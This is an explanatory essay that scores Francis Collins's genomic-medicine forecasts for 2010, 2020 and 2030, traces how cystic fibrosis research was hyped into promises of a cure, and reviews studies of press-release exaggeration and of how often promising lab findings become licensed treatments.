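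Testing people and warning every carrier would alarm 4,400 people who will never get the disease and reassure 500 who will. It would identify 600 of the 1,100 future patients, or 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Several variants together predict risk better than one. If people inherit 20 such variants independently, the average person carries ten, and about 6% of people carry 14 or more. If the variants' effects multiply, that 6% have at least twice the risk of someone with ten, because four extra variants multiply risk by 1.2⁴, or 2.07. Researchers build polygenic risk scores on this principle, using many more variants and weighting each by its effect.

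Researchers still disagree about how useful these scores are. Denny and Collins argue that they can predict disease about as well as rare single-gene variants do, and can find people at risk whom ordinary screening misses. Joyner and Paneth, in *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, published in January 2019, reply that the real test is whether the scores add anything to what a doctor already knows. They found that gene scores add little to the traditional risk factors for coronary heart disease. Both sides can be right, because a score may identify a few people at the extremes of risk and still be of little use for everyone else. Sturdy reports that in 2025 most experts still rated the medical value of the scores as low.

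A variant that is nearly useless for prediction may still point to a good drug target. In *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* (June 2010), Collins warned science writers against assuming that a modest effect on risk makes a gene a poor target. The relative risk measures only the effect of one natural variation, which may change the gene's activity by a few per cent, whereas a drug can block the protein almost completely or greatly increase its activity.

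Two of the first nine GWAS results for type 2 diabetes, which Collins listed on a slide, were variants near *PPARG* and *KCNJ11* that raise the risk of diabetes only a little. Yet glitazones target the protein made from *PPARG*, and sulfonylureas act on a channel that includes the protein made from *KCNJ11*. Doctors had prescribed both kinds of diabetes drug for years before the first GWAS. The drugs also work in patients without the risk variants, because everyone has the proteins. The other misconception on Collins's slide was that a drug would help only carriers.

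This example relies on hindsight, because the drugs came before the genetic findings. It shows that variants with small effects can point to good drug targets, but not how often they do. Drugs with support from human genetics have, however, succeeded in trials more often than drugs without it. A GWAS result identifies only a location in the genome, so researchers still have to work out which nearby gene is involved and whether a drug should increase or reduce its activity.

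### John, the imagined patient of 2010

In his 1999 lecture, Collins described medicine as it might have been if common diseases had strong risk genes. He invented a patient, John, who is 23 in 2010, has high cholesterol and has smoked a pack of cigarettes a day for six years. Heart attacks run in his father's family, and his father died at 48. John takes 15 genetic tests and declines ten more for diseases that nobody can yet prevent. The table shows his invented results. The last column gives the ordinary risk, which is John's lifetime risk divided by his relative risk.

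| Disease | John's relative risk | John's lifetime risk | Ordinary lifetime risk implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.4 | 7% | 18% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.3 | 10% | 33% |
| Coronary artery disease | 2.5 | 70% | 28% |
| Colon cancer | 4 | 23% | 6% |
| Lung cancer | 6 | 40% | 7% |

John's doctor prescribes drugs that suit his genes and lower his risk of heart disease to normal. He plans a colonoscopy every year from age 45. The lung cancer result frightens him into joining a support group, and he gives up smoking.

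2010 did not turn out as predicted. If the effects of variants multiply, it takes about ten with a relative risk of 1.2 each to reach a combined relative risk of six. Joyner and Paneth point out that since 1999 nobody had found a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six, whereas smoking multiplies it by 20 to 100. They also cite a review of 18 studies that does not support the idea that people change their habits when they learn their genetic risks. John's blood test, family history and smoking already gave his doctor good reasons to treat his cholesterol and tell him to stop smoking. Since 2021, US guidelines have advised nearly everyone to start screening for bowel cancer at 45, whatever their genes.

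Khoury's pessimistic forecast was more accurate, at least for common diseases. Collins's lecture presented John's case to doctors as a picture of their own practice eleven years later, though he called it hypothetical and some of the genes in it were openly made up. Slides on the website of NHGRI, the US genome institute, show that Collins later told a similar story, with the doctor's warning moved from 2010 to 2023. In that story, the doctor of a girl called Hope, born in 2003, encourages her family to have their genomes analysed, and Hope learns that she has three times the normal risk of a heart attack.

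### Collins's lists, item by item

Around 2000 Collins also began showing audiences lists of predictions for medicine in 2010, 2020 and 2030. These lists are unusually well suited to scoring because the predictions have dates and Collins kept the slides. But they rarely define success, so the resolution criteria in the tables below were chosen in hindsight, and another judge could reasonably choose stricter or looser ones.

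For the twentieth anniversary of the draft genome's publication, the trade magazine GEN asked experts about a selection of the forecasts. In 2021, Denny and Collins described how far genetics had entered ordinary care. Several of GEN's experts ran companies in the field they were judging, and Collins was assessing his own work, so their admissions of failure are more convincing than their praise.

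| Prediction for 2010 | Resolution criterion | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions | Doctors can order validated tests for 12 diseases before symptoms appear | Met for rare inherited diseases, missed for common ones | Tests for Huntington's and inherited breast cancer were older than the forecast. In 2010 Collins called prediction for common diseases "still quite limited" |
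| Ways to reduce the risk for several of these | A proven measure exists for at least three | Met, but already true in 1999 | Collins's 1999 lecture listed effective treatment for haemochromatosis, phenylketonuria and inherited high cholesterol |
| Many primary-care doctors begin to practise genetic medicine | A quarter of US primary-care doctors regularly use genetic tests | Probably missed | An expert told GEN in 2021 that doctors' training remained "well short of the goal" |
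| Genetic testing of embryos before implantation is widely available, and its limits are fiercely debated | Most US fertility clinics offer it, and its limits are a live public issue | Met | Most clinics offered it before 2010, and ethicists argued over its use for milder conditions |
| A US ban on genetic discrimination | Federal law stops insurers and employers from using genetic results | Mostly met | A law of May 2008 covers health insurance and jobs, but not life insurance |
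| Access to genetic medicine remains unequal | Poorer people and countries get less of it | Met | Tens of millions of Americans had no health insurance, and poor countries had few genetic services |

Four of the six predictions came true or nearly did, but none of the four required a new treatment. Two were about law and access, one was about a technique that fertility clinics already had, and the fourth described measures that doctors were already using. The predictions that depended on strong risk genes for common diseases did worse.

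The 2020 list was more ambitious because it dealt with treatment.

| Prediction for 2020 | Resolution criterion | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-based designer drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and other diseases come on the market | Regulators approve a drug for each of the two named diseases, aimed at a target that human genetics revealed | Missed for both, met for high cholesterol | The PCSK9 drugs of 2015 lower cholesterol. Joyner and Paneth note that the clue came from rare families and not from GWAS |
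| Doctors match cancer treatment precisely to the tumour's molecular fingerprint | Most cancer patients get a drug chosen by their tumour's DNA | Partly met | Routine in some lung, breast and bowel cancers, according to GEN, but only a small share of all patients had a suitable mutation |
| Genetic tests guide prescriptions as standard practice for many drugs | Most US hospitals test patients before prescribing at least ten common drugs | Missed | Denny and Collins found that only a few US medical centres had adopted such testing for inherited variants |
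| Diagnosis of mental illness transformed, new therapies under study, attitudes shifting | Doctors use a biological test to diagnose a major mental illness | Missed | Psychiatrists still diagnosed from symptoms. The other two parts would be true in almost any decade |
| Technology suggests that germline gene therapy, which alters the genes children inherit, could be safe | An international expert panel judges it safe enough to try | Missed | An international commission said in 2020 that it was not yet safe, two years after a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of gene-edited babies |

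None of the five forecasts fully came true, though the one for cancer came closest. Joyner and Paneth cite a randomised trial in which cancer patients whose drugs were chosen by sequencing their tumours did no better than patients on conventional treatment. They also cite trials in which using genetic tests to set the dose of warfarin brought no benefit. Warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow safe dose range, had looked like an ideal case for such testing.

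The "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" that Collins had forecast for about 2015 to 2020 did not happen either. An article from NIH (2018), which Collins then directed, acknowledged that many of the genome project's promises "remain unrealized". In 2021 Denny and Collins wrote that doctors used genomics mainly for rare diseases and certain cancers.

The forecasts for 2030 are still open. The third column of the next table shows how each one stood in late 2026.

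| Prediction for 2030 | Resolution criterion | Outcome to date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive genomics-based health care is the norm | Most patients in rich countries have genome data that their doctors use | Open, far behind | Sturdy found in 2025 that the benefits were generally modest or limited to small groups |
| Individualised preventive medicine is available | Public health systems offer prevention plans based on genetic risk | Open, partly there | Companies sell risk scores, but their medical value is in doubt |
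| Researchers have pinpointed environmental factors, and how they interact with genes, for many diseases | Known interactions shape medical advice for ten common diseases | Open, behind | In 2021 doctors still relied on what patients reported about their exposures, according to Denny and Collins |
| Molecular surveillance detects illness early | National screening programmes use molecular blood tests | Open, started | In 2024 the FDA approved a blood test for tumour DNA as a way to screen for bowel cancer |
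| Gene therapy and gene-based drugs are available for many diseases | Approved treatments for at least 20 diseases, including several common ones | Open, on course for rare diseases only | Approved gene therapies for inherited disease in 2026 mostly treat rare conditions |
| A full computer model of a human cell replaces many laboratory experiments | Drug companies routinely use such a model instead of testing cells | Open, behind | Researchers have models of some of a cell's processes but not a full replacement for the cell |
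| Average life span reaches 90 | US life expectancy at birth reaches 90 | Open, almost certain to fail | It is about 79 in the United States and about 84 in Japan |
| Major anti-technology movements are active | Such movements influence legislation | Open, but hard to fail | Collins and colleagues described these movements as "already active" in about 2000 |
| Serious debate about humans taking charge of their own evolution | Governments or scientific academies hold formal discussions | Open, in effect already met | Scientific academies have held international summits on human gene editing since 2015 |

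The life span forecast is the easiest to check. Collins forecast a life span of 90 at a meeting in Lyon, according to the Progress Educational Trust. In a talk at Harvard in February 2001, he said only that the human life span "ought to increase", Harvard Magazine reported. Life span probably will increase, but the forecast of 90 will almost certainly prove wrong.

Sequencing went better than Collins expected. One of the 2030 forecasts that GEN examined was that sequencing a person's whole genome would cost less than $1,000. The sequencing company Illumina said it had reached that price in 2014, 16 years early. Between 1999 and 2009, the cost of sequencing fell about 14,000-fold. Collins estimated that the search for the cystic fibrosis gene had cost $50 million by 1989, and that by 2010 a good graduate student could have done it in a few days. Denny and Collins put the price of a genome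 at $500 in 2021 and expected it to fall to $20 by 2030. Engineers could tell right away whether a change to the machines had lowered the price, without waiting to see whether patients got better.

### Two verdicts on the same forecasts

In April 2010 Collins reprinted the six forecasts for that year and judged that all had come true, "with some caveats". Nine years later Joyner and Paneth concluded that the assumptions behind the genetic revolution were unsound, and that after nearly two decades the genome project had made no difference to life expectancy or any other measure of public health. They and Collins disagree mostly because they chose different forecasts and interpreted them differently.

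None of the six predictions on Collins's list was that patients would be healthier, so the same article could count all six as correct and still describe the consequences for clinical medicine as "modest". A blog post published days later, *The efficacy of predicting gene prediction* (2010), objected that several of the six had been easy or were already happening. The list also left out the case of John, as well as forecasts that would have scored worse. Collins had said at Harvard that by 2010 "we'll understand the genetic basis of most diseases", in the magazine's paraphrase, and in 2010 this was plainly untrue of the common ones.

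Whether a forecast came true could also depend on its wording. At the White House briefing, Collins said only that doctors would have the potential to offer people information about their risks. By 2007 companies were selling tests that gave this information, and Collins took one and found it "rather riveting", though he admitted that many of the predictions were of limited medical use. On the slide, the forecast was tests for "a dozen conditions", a number that could be reached by counting rare diseases. In *Global Agenda*, Collins expected validated tests for as many as a dozen common conditions. The first two versions came true and the third did not, although a casual listener would have taken all three for the same prediction.

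The wording of the slides also varied. The discrimination forecast printed in *Nature* in April 2010, which Collins said was verbatim, was for "a ban". The version on the slides from June predicted "reasonably effective" federal solutions to both discrimination and loss of privacy. That prediction is harder to judge and arguably harder to achieve.

Forecasts also look more accurate when their dates are marked leniently. GEN concluded that the forecasts had been "fairly accurate overall". One of them was that gene therapy would succeed for a few conditions by 2010, and the magazine said this came true "just a little later", citing a US approval in 2017. Seven years is a long delay for a ten-year forecast. If success means that a treatment works, rather than that a regulator has approved it, a better defence is that gene therapy had already given children with severe immune deficiencies working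 immune systems before 2010.

Collins also kept pushing back the predicted date of the revolution. In 2000 he put it 15 or 20 years away. In 2010 he told HealthDay that most of it lay "in the next 10 to 20 years", and wrote in *A genome story* that benefits would arrive over one or two decades, "or however long it takes". Denny and Collins now expect genomics to be routine in 2030. In 2010 Collins explained the slow start with a "First Law of Technology", that people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate the long-term ones. The law may well be true, but it can excuse any failed forecast unless someone specifies how long the long term is.

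Joyner and Paneth reached the opposite result by scoring the undated diagram of the path from gene to treatment in Collins's 1999 lecture, rather than the dated lists, and by judging each branch mainly by what it had done for common diseases. In a version of their argument for the news site STAT, which the Center for Genetics and Society's *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true* reproduces in part, they wrote that scientists had predicted a transformation of medical care by 2010. Collins had forecast risk tests and preventive care for that year and the transformation of treatment for later. Life expectancy is also a severe measure, because a drug can save nearly everyone with a rare disease without changing the national average.

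Their criticism was largely right about common diseases. GWAS had not found genes that predict who will fall ill, John's relative risks were far too high, and doctors did not routinely use genetic tests when prescribing. They were less reliable on rare diseases, conceding that gene therapy had shown promising results in several but dismissing the new cystic fibrosis drugs as having "modest effects but huge costs".

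As evidence they cited a study of Orkambi, a drug whose benefit could fairly be called "modest". But ivacaftor had already helped patients much more, though it suited only a few. In October 2019, nine months after their article appeared, US regulators approved Trikafta, which worked even better and suited most patients.

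## How a cautious finding becomes a promise of a cure

The cystic fibrosis papers of 1989 described a gene, its most common mutation and a probable role for its protein. In 1994 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation told potential donors in a mailer that researchers had "the key to unlock the final secrets" of the disease and that a cure would take "a few more years", according to Motherboard's *The Cure Culture*. Robert Beall of the foundation had forecast "a few years" in 1990, so the expected wait had not shortened in four years.

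Press coverage had brought the claim closer to a promise of a cure. In August 1989 the Toronto Star reported that researchers called the discovery "the biggest breakthrough in the history of human genetics". It quoted Ashley Dyer, a four-year-old patient who had taken part in the research, as saying "cure time is coming". Dyer died of complications of the disease in 2011, aged 25. In 1993 Sports Illustrated wrote that scientists "were closing in on a cure".

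The promise of a cure left out several caveats. Even keen supporters of gene therapy admitted that patients would need it repeatedly. A gene delivered to the lungs also does nothing for the pancreas. Motherboard cites the historian Keith Wailoo, who argues that campaigners deliberately presented cystic fibrosis as a lung disease because a cure for one organ seemed plausible and was easier for politicians to understand. A parent reading the mailer could hardly have guessed that "a cure" meant, at best, a repeated treatment for one of the affected organs.

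### Measuring the exaggeration

In 2004 two Canadian researchers, Tania Bubela and Timothy Caulfield, published a comparison of more than 600 newspaper articles about genetic research with the scientific papers behind them. *Pharmacogenetics and the print media*, a later study, reports that about a third of those articles contained an exaggerated claim. It found a similar share, 29%, in 96 British articles on matching drugs to patients' genes. Progress Educational Trust's *No evidence of media genohype* treated the Canadian result as reassuring because most of the articles had not exaggerated the science.

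Caulfield (2018) recalls in *Spinning the Genome* that the headlines were twice as likely as the articles to exaggerate moderately or highly. Many people see only the headline. Caulfield cites a study of 2.8 million shares on Twitter in which 59% of people never opened the link.

A press release usually comes between a paper and a newspaper story, so comparing only the paper and the story doesn't show who added the exaggeration. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues therefore compared all three in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014). They collected 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the paper behind each one and 668 related news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the claim in the paper, for example if "linked to cancer" became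 "increases cancer risk".

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows both sets of results, with the 2011 figure first.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
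|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger health advice than in the paper | 40%, then 51% | 58%, then 49% | 17%, then 60% |
| A cause claimed from a mere correlation | 33%, then 27% | 81%, then 82% | 18%, then 16% |
| Results in animals or cells applied to people | 36%, then 21% | 86%, then 72% | 10%, then 9% |

For the second and third kinds, journalists mostly repeated the universities' press releases and seldom added exaggerations of their own. The link between exaggeration in press releases and in the news disappeared for advice, probably because advice is hard to classify. A press officer who describes the benefits of chocolate and adds a sensible warning against eating too much, for example, counts as exaggerating.

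Dutch researchers found the same link in 129 press releases from 2015. When a release exaggerated, 92% of the news reports did too, compared with 6% when it did not, according to Leiden University's *Exaggeration in medical news starts with the press release* (2018). Exaggeration was less common in the Dutch sample, occurring in 20% of press releases and 29% of news articles (*Relatie tussen overdrijving in academische persberichten en in nieuwsmedia*).

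These studies are observational, and some papers may tempt both press officers and journalists into the same mistake. The studies also use the paper as the baseline, so they miss any faults in the paper itself. Caulfield cites a review that found some favourable spin in 39% of biomedical abstracts. He had warned in *The Commercialisation of Medical and Scientific Reporting* (2004) that commercial influence on research can reach the public in this way, through news stories that report the results accurately.

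The press-release studies also did not measure claims about how soon a treatment would come or how many patients it would help, which matter most in a promise of a cure. Benjaminy and Bubela (2014) came closer to measuring them in *Ocular gene transfer in the spotlight*, which analysed 158 articles about gene therapy for inherited eye diseases, published between 1990 and 2012 in leading American, British and Canadian newspapers. All the articles mentioned benefits, but only 43% mentioned any risk, and 65% did not give the number of patients in the research. Journalists mentioned a complete cure more often than any lesser result, such as slower loss of sight, although the researchers considered a cure clinically infeasible.

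Of those articles, 87% gave no date for trials or treatment. By contrast, according to Caulfield, almost 70% of newspaper stories about stem cells in one study predicted treatments within five to ten years or sooner, and scientists were the main source of these forecasts. Readers of either kind of story would have learned little about the real wait, because a cure with no date sounds close, and five to ten years is short for the path from laboratory to approval.

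Journalists have not become much more cautious since gene therapies reached the market. For *Promises Past and Future* (2025), Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues read 176 British and American newspaper articles on gene therapy from 2020 to April 2023. The coverage was consistently positive and included few critical voices, despite the therapies' very high prices, doubts about how long their effects last, and the failure of some gene therapy companies.

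### Who gains from a bold claim

Scientists need grants, and reviewers ask what the research will achieve. Trinh and Turner (2025), in *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole*, point out that researchers can lose their jobs if they don't win outside funding, and some must raise their whole salary from grants. In anonymous interviews that Caulfield cites, senior researchers admitted that the benefits they forecast in grant applications were "made-up stories" told to "get the money". A well-known geneticist once told Caulfield to stop criticising personalised medicine or the money would go to stem cell research.

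Universities want publicity because it helps them attract donations and government support. Their press officers share the blame for exaggerated press releases with scientists, who normally approve them. In a preliminary survey by Sumner and colleagues, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own press releases were exaggerated. Press officers tend to think they have been balanced, so a good deal of the exaggeration is probably unintentional. News organisations have also laid off many of the specialist reporters who might have caught it.

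A biotechnology company has to raise money years before it has anything to sell. Sturdy (2017), in *Personalised Medicine and the Economy of Biotechnological Promise*, describes how patents and early announcements came to stand in for future profits. In the 1980s some companies and laboratories engaged in what critics called "cloning by press conference", announcing newly isolated genes before any journal had published the work, partly to impress investors.

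Patient organisations depend on donors, who respond better to a cure than to a slightly better inhaler. In the 1990s, the American researcher Alan Stockdale studied the cystic fibrosis community through 40 interviews and 15,000 messages from a patients' email list. One patient told him that the foundation was guilty of "playing up research advances for the sake of raking in more dough". Politicians benefit from a promise as soon as they announce it, and may leave office before anyone can judge whether it came true. Bill Clinton had seven months left in office when he promised in 2000 that genome science would revolutionise the treatment of most diseases.

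The evidence that exaggeration wins more publicity is less clear. Sumner and colleagues and Bratton and colleagues each compared news coverage of releases with and without each of the three kinds of exaggeration, and found no significant difference. Exaggerated releases did slightly better in all six comparisons, by between 1 and 12 percentage points, but the comparisons overlap because one release can exaggerate in several ways. The Dutch researchers found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Together, the results fit a small advantage better than none.

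Caveats did not appear to reduce news coverage. In the 2011 sample, 69% of press releases that qualified a causal claim got coverage, compared with 51% of those that did not. The numbers were small, and press officers may have added caveats only when they were already sure of attention.

Forecasters face little penalty for being wrong because few people check. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* looked at studies linking a disease to a possible cause or marker. Outside lifestyle topics, newspapers covered 13.1% of the first studies of a link but only 1.2% of the follow-ups, which can show whether the first result was right. Sturdy adds that the public often overlooks a broken promise as long as science seems useful overall. Beall's 1990 forecast failed, and the people who had relied on it suffered the consequences. Beall went on to run the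 foundation and deserves much of the credit for the drugs that came later.

### Promises that put people to work

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study what a promise does in the present more than whether it comes true. Sturdy writes that a promise is "a commitment, which serves to orient and align collective action". When a minister promises a genetic revolution, funders set money aside, universities hire researchers to compete for that money, and companies build machines for the researchers to use. All these people then have jobs or investments that depend on the promise, which gives them a reason to repeat it. When a scientist, a company and a minister all make the same promise, they may therefore not be giving three independent opinions.

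British genomics policy, which Sturdy has followed over 25 years, shows how a promise can survive even when what was first promised doesn't happen. At the White House event in June 2000, Tony Blair, speaking by satellite, described a revolution whose implications "far surpass even the discovery of antibiotics". The hope then was to find the genes behind common diseases. The government planned a national store of DNA and health records, UK Biobank, and expected further discoveries from six new "genetics knowledge parks". In 2003 it announced extra money for genetics centres in the National Health Service (NHS), mainly to handle the tests that everyone expected to follow.

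From 2007 on, researchers found gene variants for common diseases, but their effects were too small for doctors to use. In December 2012 the government launched the 100,000 Genomes Project, with an initial £100 million, to sequence the DNA of NHS patients. Officials still spoke of transforming healthcare, but now for "patients with cancer and rare diseases", and hardly mentioned common ones. They emphasised cancer first, and the government said experts predicted that the resulting drugs could greatly reduce early deaths from cancer "within a generation". Sturdy judges that the effect on cancer patients has so far been limited, except in some specific cancers.

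By 2017 gene discovery was producing better results for rare diseases. A study of 12,000 children with severe, unexplained developmental disorders had found a genetic diagnosis for about 40% of them. The diagnoses ended years of uncertainty for many families and helped some get care, but most of the children still had no treatment aimed at the cause.

A promise of economic growth had accompanied the medical promises from the start, and it became more prominent. In 2012 the prime minister, David Cameron, wanted Britain to become "the world leader in this emerging industrial sector". Five years later England's chief medical officer included investment, jobs and skilled workers in a list of what society would gain from genomic medicine, and put faster access to treatments last.

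Each change made the promise easier to keep. A diagnosis is much easier to deliver than a treatment, and a project can attract investment before it helps any patient. The sequencing company Illumina signed a £78 million contract with the project in 2014 and invested about £160 million in return, which a minister could fairly call a success. It is also reasonable to revise a promise when the evidence changes. But the new version offered little to people with heart disease or diabetes, whom the revolution was originally meant to help.

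### Is the optimism necessary?

The defence of hype is that new fields need large sums of money before they can prove anything, and nobody will fund a field that presents only its doubts. Even Caulfield, a persistent critic, accepts that scientists need some enthusiasm to win over funders and colleagues.

For *The UK's 100,000 Genomes Project* (2017), Samuel and Farsides interviewed 20 people in 2016 who worked for or with Genomics England, the state-owned company running the project. The project aimed to sequence 100,000 genomes by 2017, and had sequenced just over 17,000 by early that year. Some interviewees called the target naive or impossible. Others, and sometimes the same people, said the pressure had got things done. Hospitals normally preserved tumour samples in a way that damages DNA, so the project needed them to change how they handled tissue. One interviewee had heard that every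 earlier attempt to reform hospital pathology had failed, and thought this one was working because it had moved too fast for opposition to form.

The project passed 100,000 genomes in December 2018, about a year late. That is a good result for a target that insiders had thought impossible. However, the interviewees came from a list that Genomics England supplied, and we can't know how the project would have gone without the deadline. Managers could also speed up the work with more staff and better transport. Those measures could not have sped up the cystic fibrosis trials of the 1990s, because the researchers did not know how to get enough of the gene into the right cells.

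Another argument for optimism is that the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor might not exist without it. Families raised money in the hope of a cure, and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation spent some of it on the search for the drug. In 2014 the foundation sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion. But this doesn't show that donors needed to hear that a cure was "a few more years" away. They might have given as much to a charity that said it didn't know when a cure would come, and none of these studies tested that.

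Sturdy's own objection to policing hype is that people can tell it from a legitimate promise only in hindsight, and that a ban on unlikely promises would also stop some unexpected successes. But judging whether a speaker's confidence fits the evidence requires much less hindsight than knowing whether the promise will be kept. In 1990 Michael Welsh, whose laboratory had just corrected the defect in cells, was publicly asking which cells needed the gene, so anyone could have seen then that "a few years" assumed a favourable answer.

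Much of the harm falls on patients and their families. Stockdale found that few patients cared much about gene therapy research and that most wanted improvements to the treatments they already used. Stockdale thought the foundation neglected patient education because it was so focused on a cure. The Motherboard writer, whose best friend died of cystic fibrosis at 25, was less angry about the death than about having been told that the friend would live. Joshua Stokell, a patient who became a cystic fibrosis researcher and who died at 36, days after being interviewed, described growing up as a gradual and "very disappointing" realisation that no cure would make him healthy.

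Hope can also affect consent to risky trials, since volunteers for early safety trials often expect to get better. Benjaminy and Bubela cite interviews with 41 patients, clinicians and patient advocates connected with an early eye trial. The patients had high hopes, paid little attention to the risks and were confused about when a treatment might be available. The interviews can't show that newspapers caused this, but about half the British and American articles, and three quarters of the Canadian ones, blurred the difference between research and treatment, so they would not have cleared up the confusion. Trinh and Turner also warn that hopeful news stories make it easier to believe advertising from clinics that sell unproven stem cell treatments.

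Money spent pursuing a promised cure is not available for other research. The focus on gene therapy for cystic fibrosis may have delayed the search for drugs. More broadly, Sturdy argues that personalised medicine has produced expensive new drugs for small groups of patients while research on prevention, or on better use of cheap old drugs, has been underfunded. Manufacturers have little reason to fund a test that would reduce the number of people who take their product.

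The evidence that hype destroys trust is weaker. CMAJ's *Popping the genetics bubble* (2012) described a backlash against genomics, and many critics warn of a worse one. Trinh and Turner share the worry but acknowledge that some researchers find little evidence that exaggeration reduces trust. Hilberg and colleagues expected disappointment to make newspapers more sober about gene therapy, but if anything they found a second wave of enthusiasm. If that is typical, exaggeration is even less likely to correct itself, because the public keeps rewarding it.

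Scrutiny may work better. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported that press releases overstated causes less often after researchers had drawn attention to the problem. Claims about people based on animal studies also became less common between 2011 and 2014–15, a period when British universities agreed to be more open about their animal research.

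### Telling a forecast from an appeal

A forecast is meant to inform people, but the same sentence can also be an appeal to give, invest or vote. Readers can spot some signs of an appeal without knowing any biology.

A missed prediction is easiest to spot when it gave a date for a definite event. Around 2001 Jean Bennett, who was developing a gene therapy for inherited blindness, hoped to begin experiments in people within about two years. They began in 2007, about four years later than she had hoped. Other dated predictions are less precise than they look. Hilberg and colleagues cite a survey in which 1,430 rare-disease researchers expected genetic therapies to be standard care for rare genetic diseases before 2036 and to cure them after that. The survey summary does not specify how many of the thousands of rare diseases would count, and it gives no deadline for the cures.

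Speakers rarely give a probability, though "a 30% chance" is much more informative than "great potential". Words like "may" are a poor substitute. Bratton and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers did not consistently distinguish between statements that something "might" cause a disease, is "linked to" it or is "associated with" it.

Forecasters also tend to name what could go wrong, as Welsh did in 1990, and to say what would show they were wrong. These features don't make a forecast accurate. John Wasmuth's predictions that the Huntington's gene was a year away had a date and a clear test, and they failed repeatedly. An honest appeal may have none of these features, but readers should not use it as evidence of when a treatment will arrive.

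Beall could have phrased the 1990 statement as a forecast. To use invented figures, Beall could have given a 70% chance that a randomised trial would show by the end of 1995 that gene therapy helps patients breathe better. The forecast could also have included the main obstacle, getting the gene into enough lung cells, and an acknowledgement that it was too confident if no trial had shown this benefit by then. Some donors might have given less, but any parent could have checked the forecast in January 1996.

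## How often and how fast promising findings become treatments

To put a figure like 70% on a promised cure, a forecaster needs some idea of how often promising laboratory work has led to treatments. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, followed 101 papers published between 1979 and 1983 that each promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. Researchers had found almost no disease genes at that time. The table shows how far the promised interventions had progressed by October 2002.

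| Stage reached | Papers | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one randomised trial with a positive result | 19 | 19% |
| A licensed use in patients | 5 | 5% |
| Extensive use | 1 | 1% |

Nearly three quarters of the promises never reached a randomised trial. Of the 19 that had a good trial result, only five went on to a licensed use. Promises that had not led to a published study in people within 10 to 12 years seldom did so later.

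Five licences out of 101 papers is a small count, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The one big success, a class of blood-pressure drugs called ACE inhibitors, was already in use before the earliest of those papers appeared. Lasker Foundation's *Cushman, David* dates the first trials of captopril, an early member of the class, to 1977 and its US approval to 1981.

### Which papers counted

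The researchers searched six leading journals, listed in Ioannidis's *Materializing research promises* as *Science*, *Nature*, *Cell* and three more specialised titles. They screened 25,190 articles for words such as "therapy", "vaccine" and "clinical", which left 562. Lovell-Badge (2013), in *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics*, reports that 101 of these made a clear promise in the abstract about a technology that was still experimental. The researchers excluded reviews, news articles, and papers about diagnosis or how a disease works.

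That last exclusion limits how well the study's results apply to gene discoveries. The 1983 *Nature* paper that linked Huntington's disease to a marker on chromosome 4 met the journal and date criteria, but the team would probably have excluded it because it was about locating a gene. The 5% yield is for papers that openly promised a treatment, so it is a useful comparison for a promise of a cure but a poor one for gene discoveries in general.

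The search also missed some successes. William Crowley, who wrote a commentary on the study, pointed to papers in the same journals on cloning growth hormone and cytokines (proteins that immune cells use as signals) that led to treatments. But he also made the record look far worse than it was by counting one widely used class of drugs against all 25,000 articles, a rate of 0.004%. Opponents of animal experiments then cited that figure as the share of animal research that benefits patients. But nobody had checked what became of the rest of the articles, and 37 of the 101 papers did not involve animals. Seven of those 37 (19%) led to a positive trial, as did 12 of the 64 animal studies (also 19%).

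### What the link with industry means

Papers with an industry author moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast as the rest (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). A later essay, *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006), gives the figure as tenfold, and threefold for papers with industry support.

The "eightfold" figure compares how quickly ideas from papers with and without an industry author entered trials. It doesn't mean that eight times as many produced a treatment, since an idea can enter a trial and fail. Nor does it mean that eight times as many will eventually be tested. Suppose that each year 2% of the untested ideas without an industry author enter a trial, and 16% of those with one. After ten years, about 18% of the first group and 83% of the second will have entered a trial, a ratio of about 4.5. After twenty years the ratio is under 3, because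 few ideas in the second group are still untested. These percentages are invented, but the ratio would shrink over time with any large difference in speed.

The association also doesn't prove that involving a company speeds up development. Companies fund research on products they already hope to sell, so a paper with a company author may describe a compound that the firm can already make, for a disease with many potential customers. That compound might have reached patients quickly whoever wrote the paper. Ioannidis may be right to conclude that companies mostly develop ideas they have worked on from the start and rarely pick up academic ones. The history of cystic fibrosis fits this conclusion, since the patients' foundation had to pay companies to look for drugs. But the data would look much the same if companies were good at choosing which research to join.

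### Later counts

Twenty years is a short time in drug development, and Lovell-Badge found that two more of the 101 promises led to licensed uses after the count ended. Regulators approved new rotavirus vaccines, which drew on the cattle virus described in one of the papers, and eflornithine became a licensed treatment for sleeping sickness. That raises the total to seven licensed uses, or 7%, two of which Lovell-Badge counts as widely used. The recount appeared on the website of a group that defends animal research, and it checked only promises that had already reached patients by 2002. Nobody seems to have traced the other 74 again, so the total could be higher than seven.

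Studies of other samples have found roughly similar results. Bailey and Balls (2020), in *Clinical impact of high-profile animal-based research reported in the UK national press*, cite a review of 76 highly cited animal studies, eight of which led to approved treatments. They also assessed 27 "breakthroughs" in animals that British newspapers had reported in 1995. Twenty-five years later, they judged one a clear success, three partial successes, three inconclusive and 20 failures.

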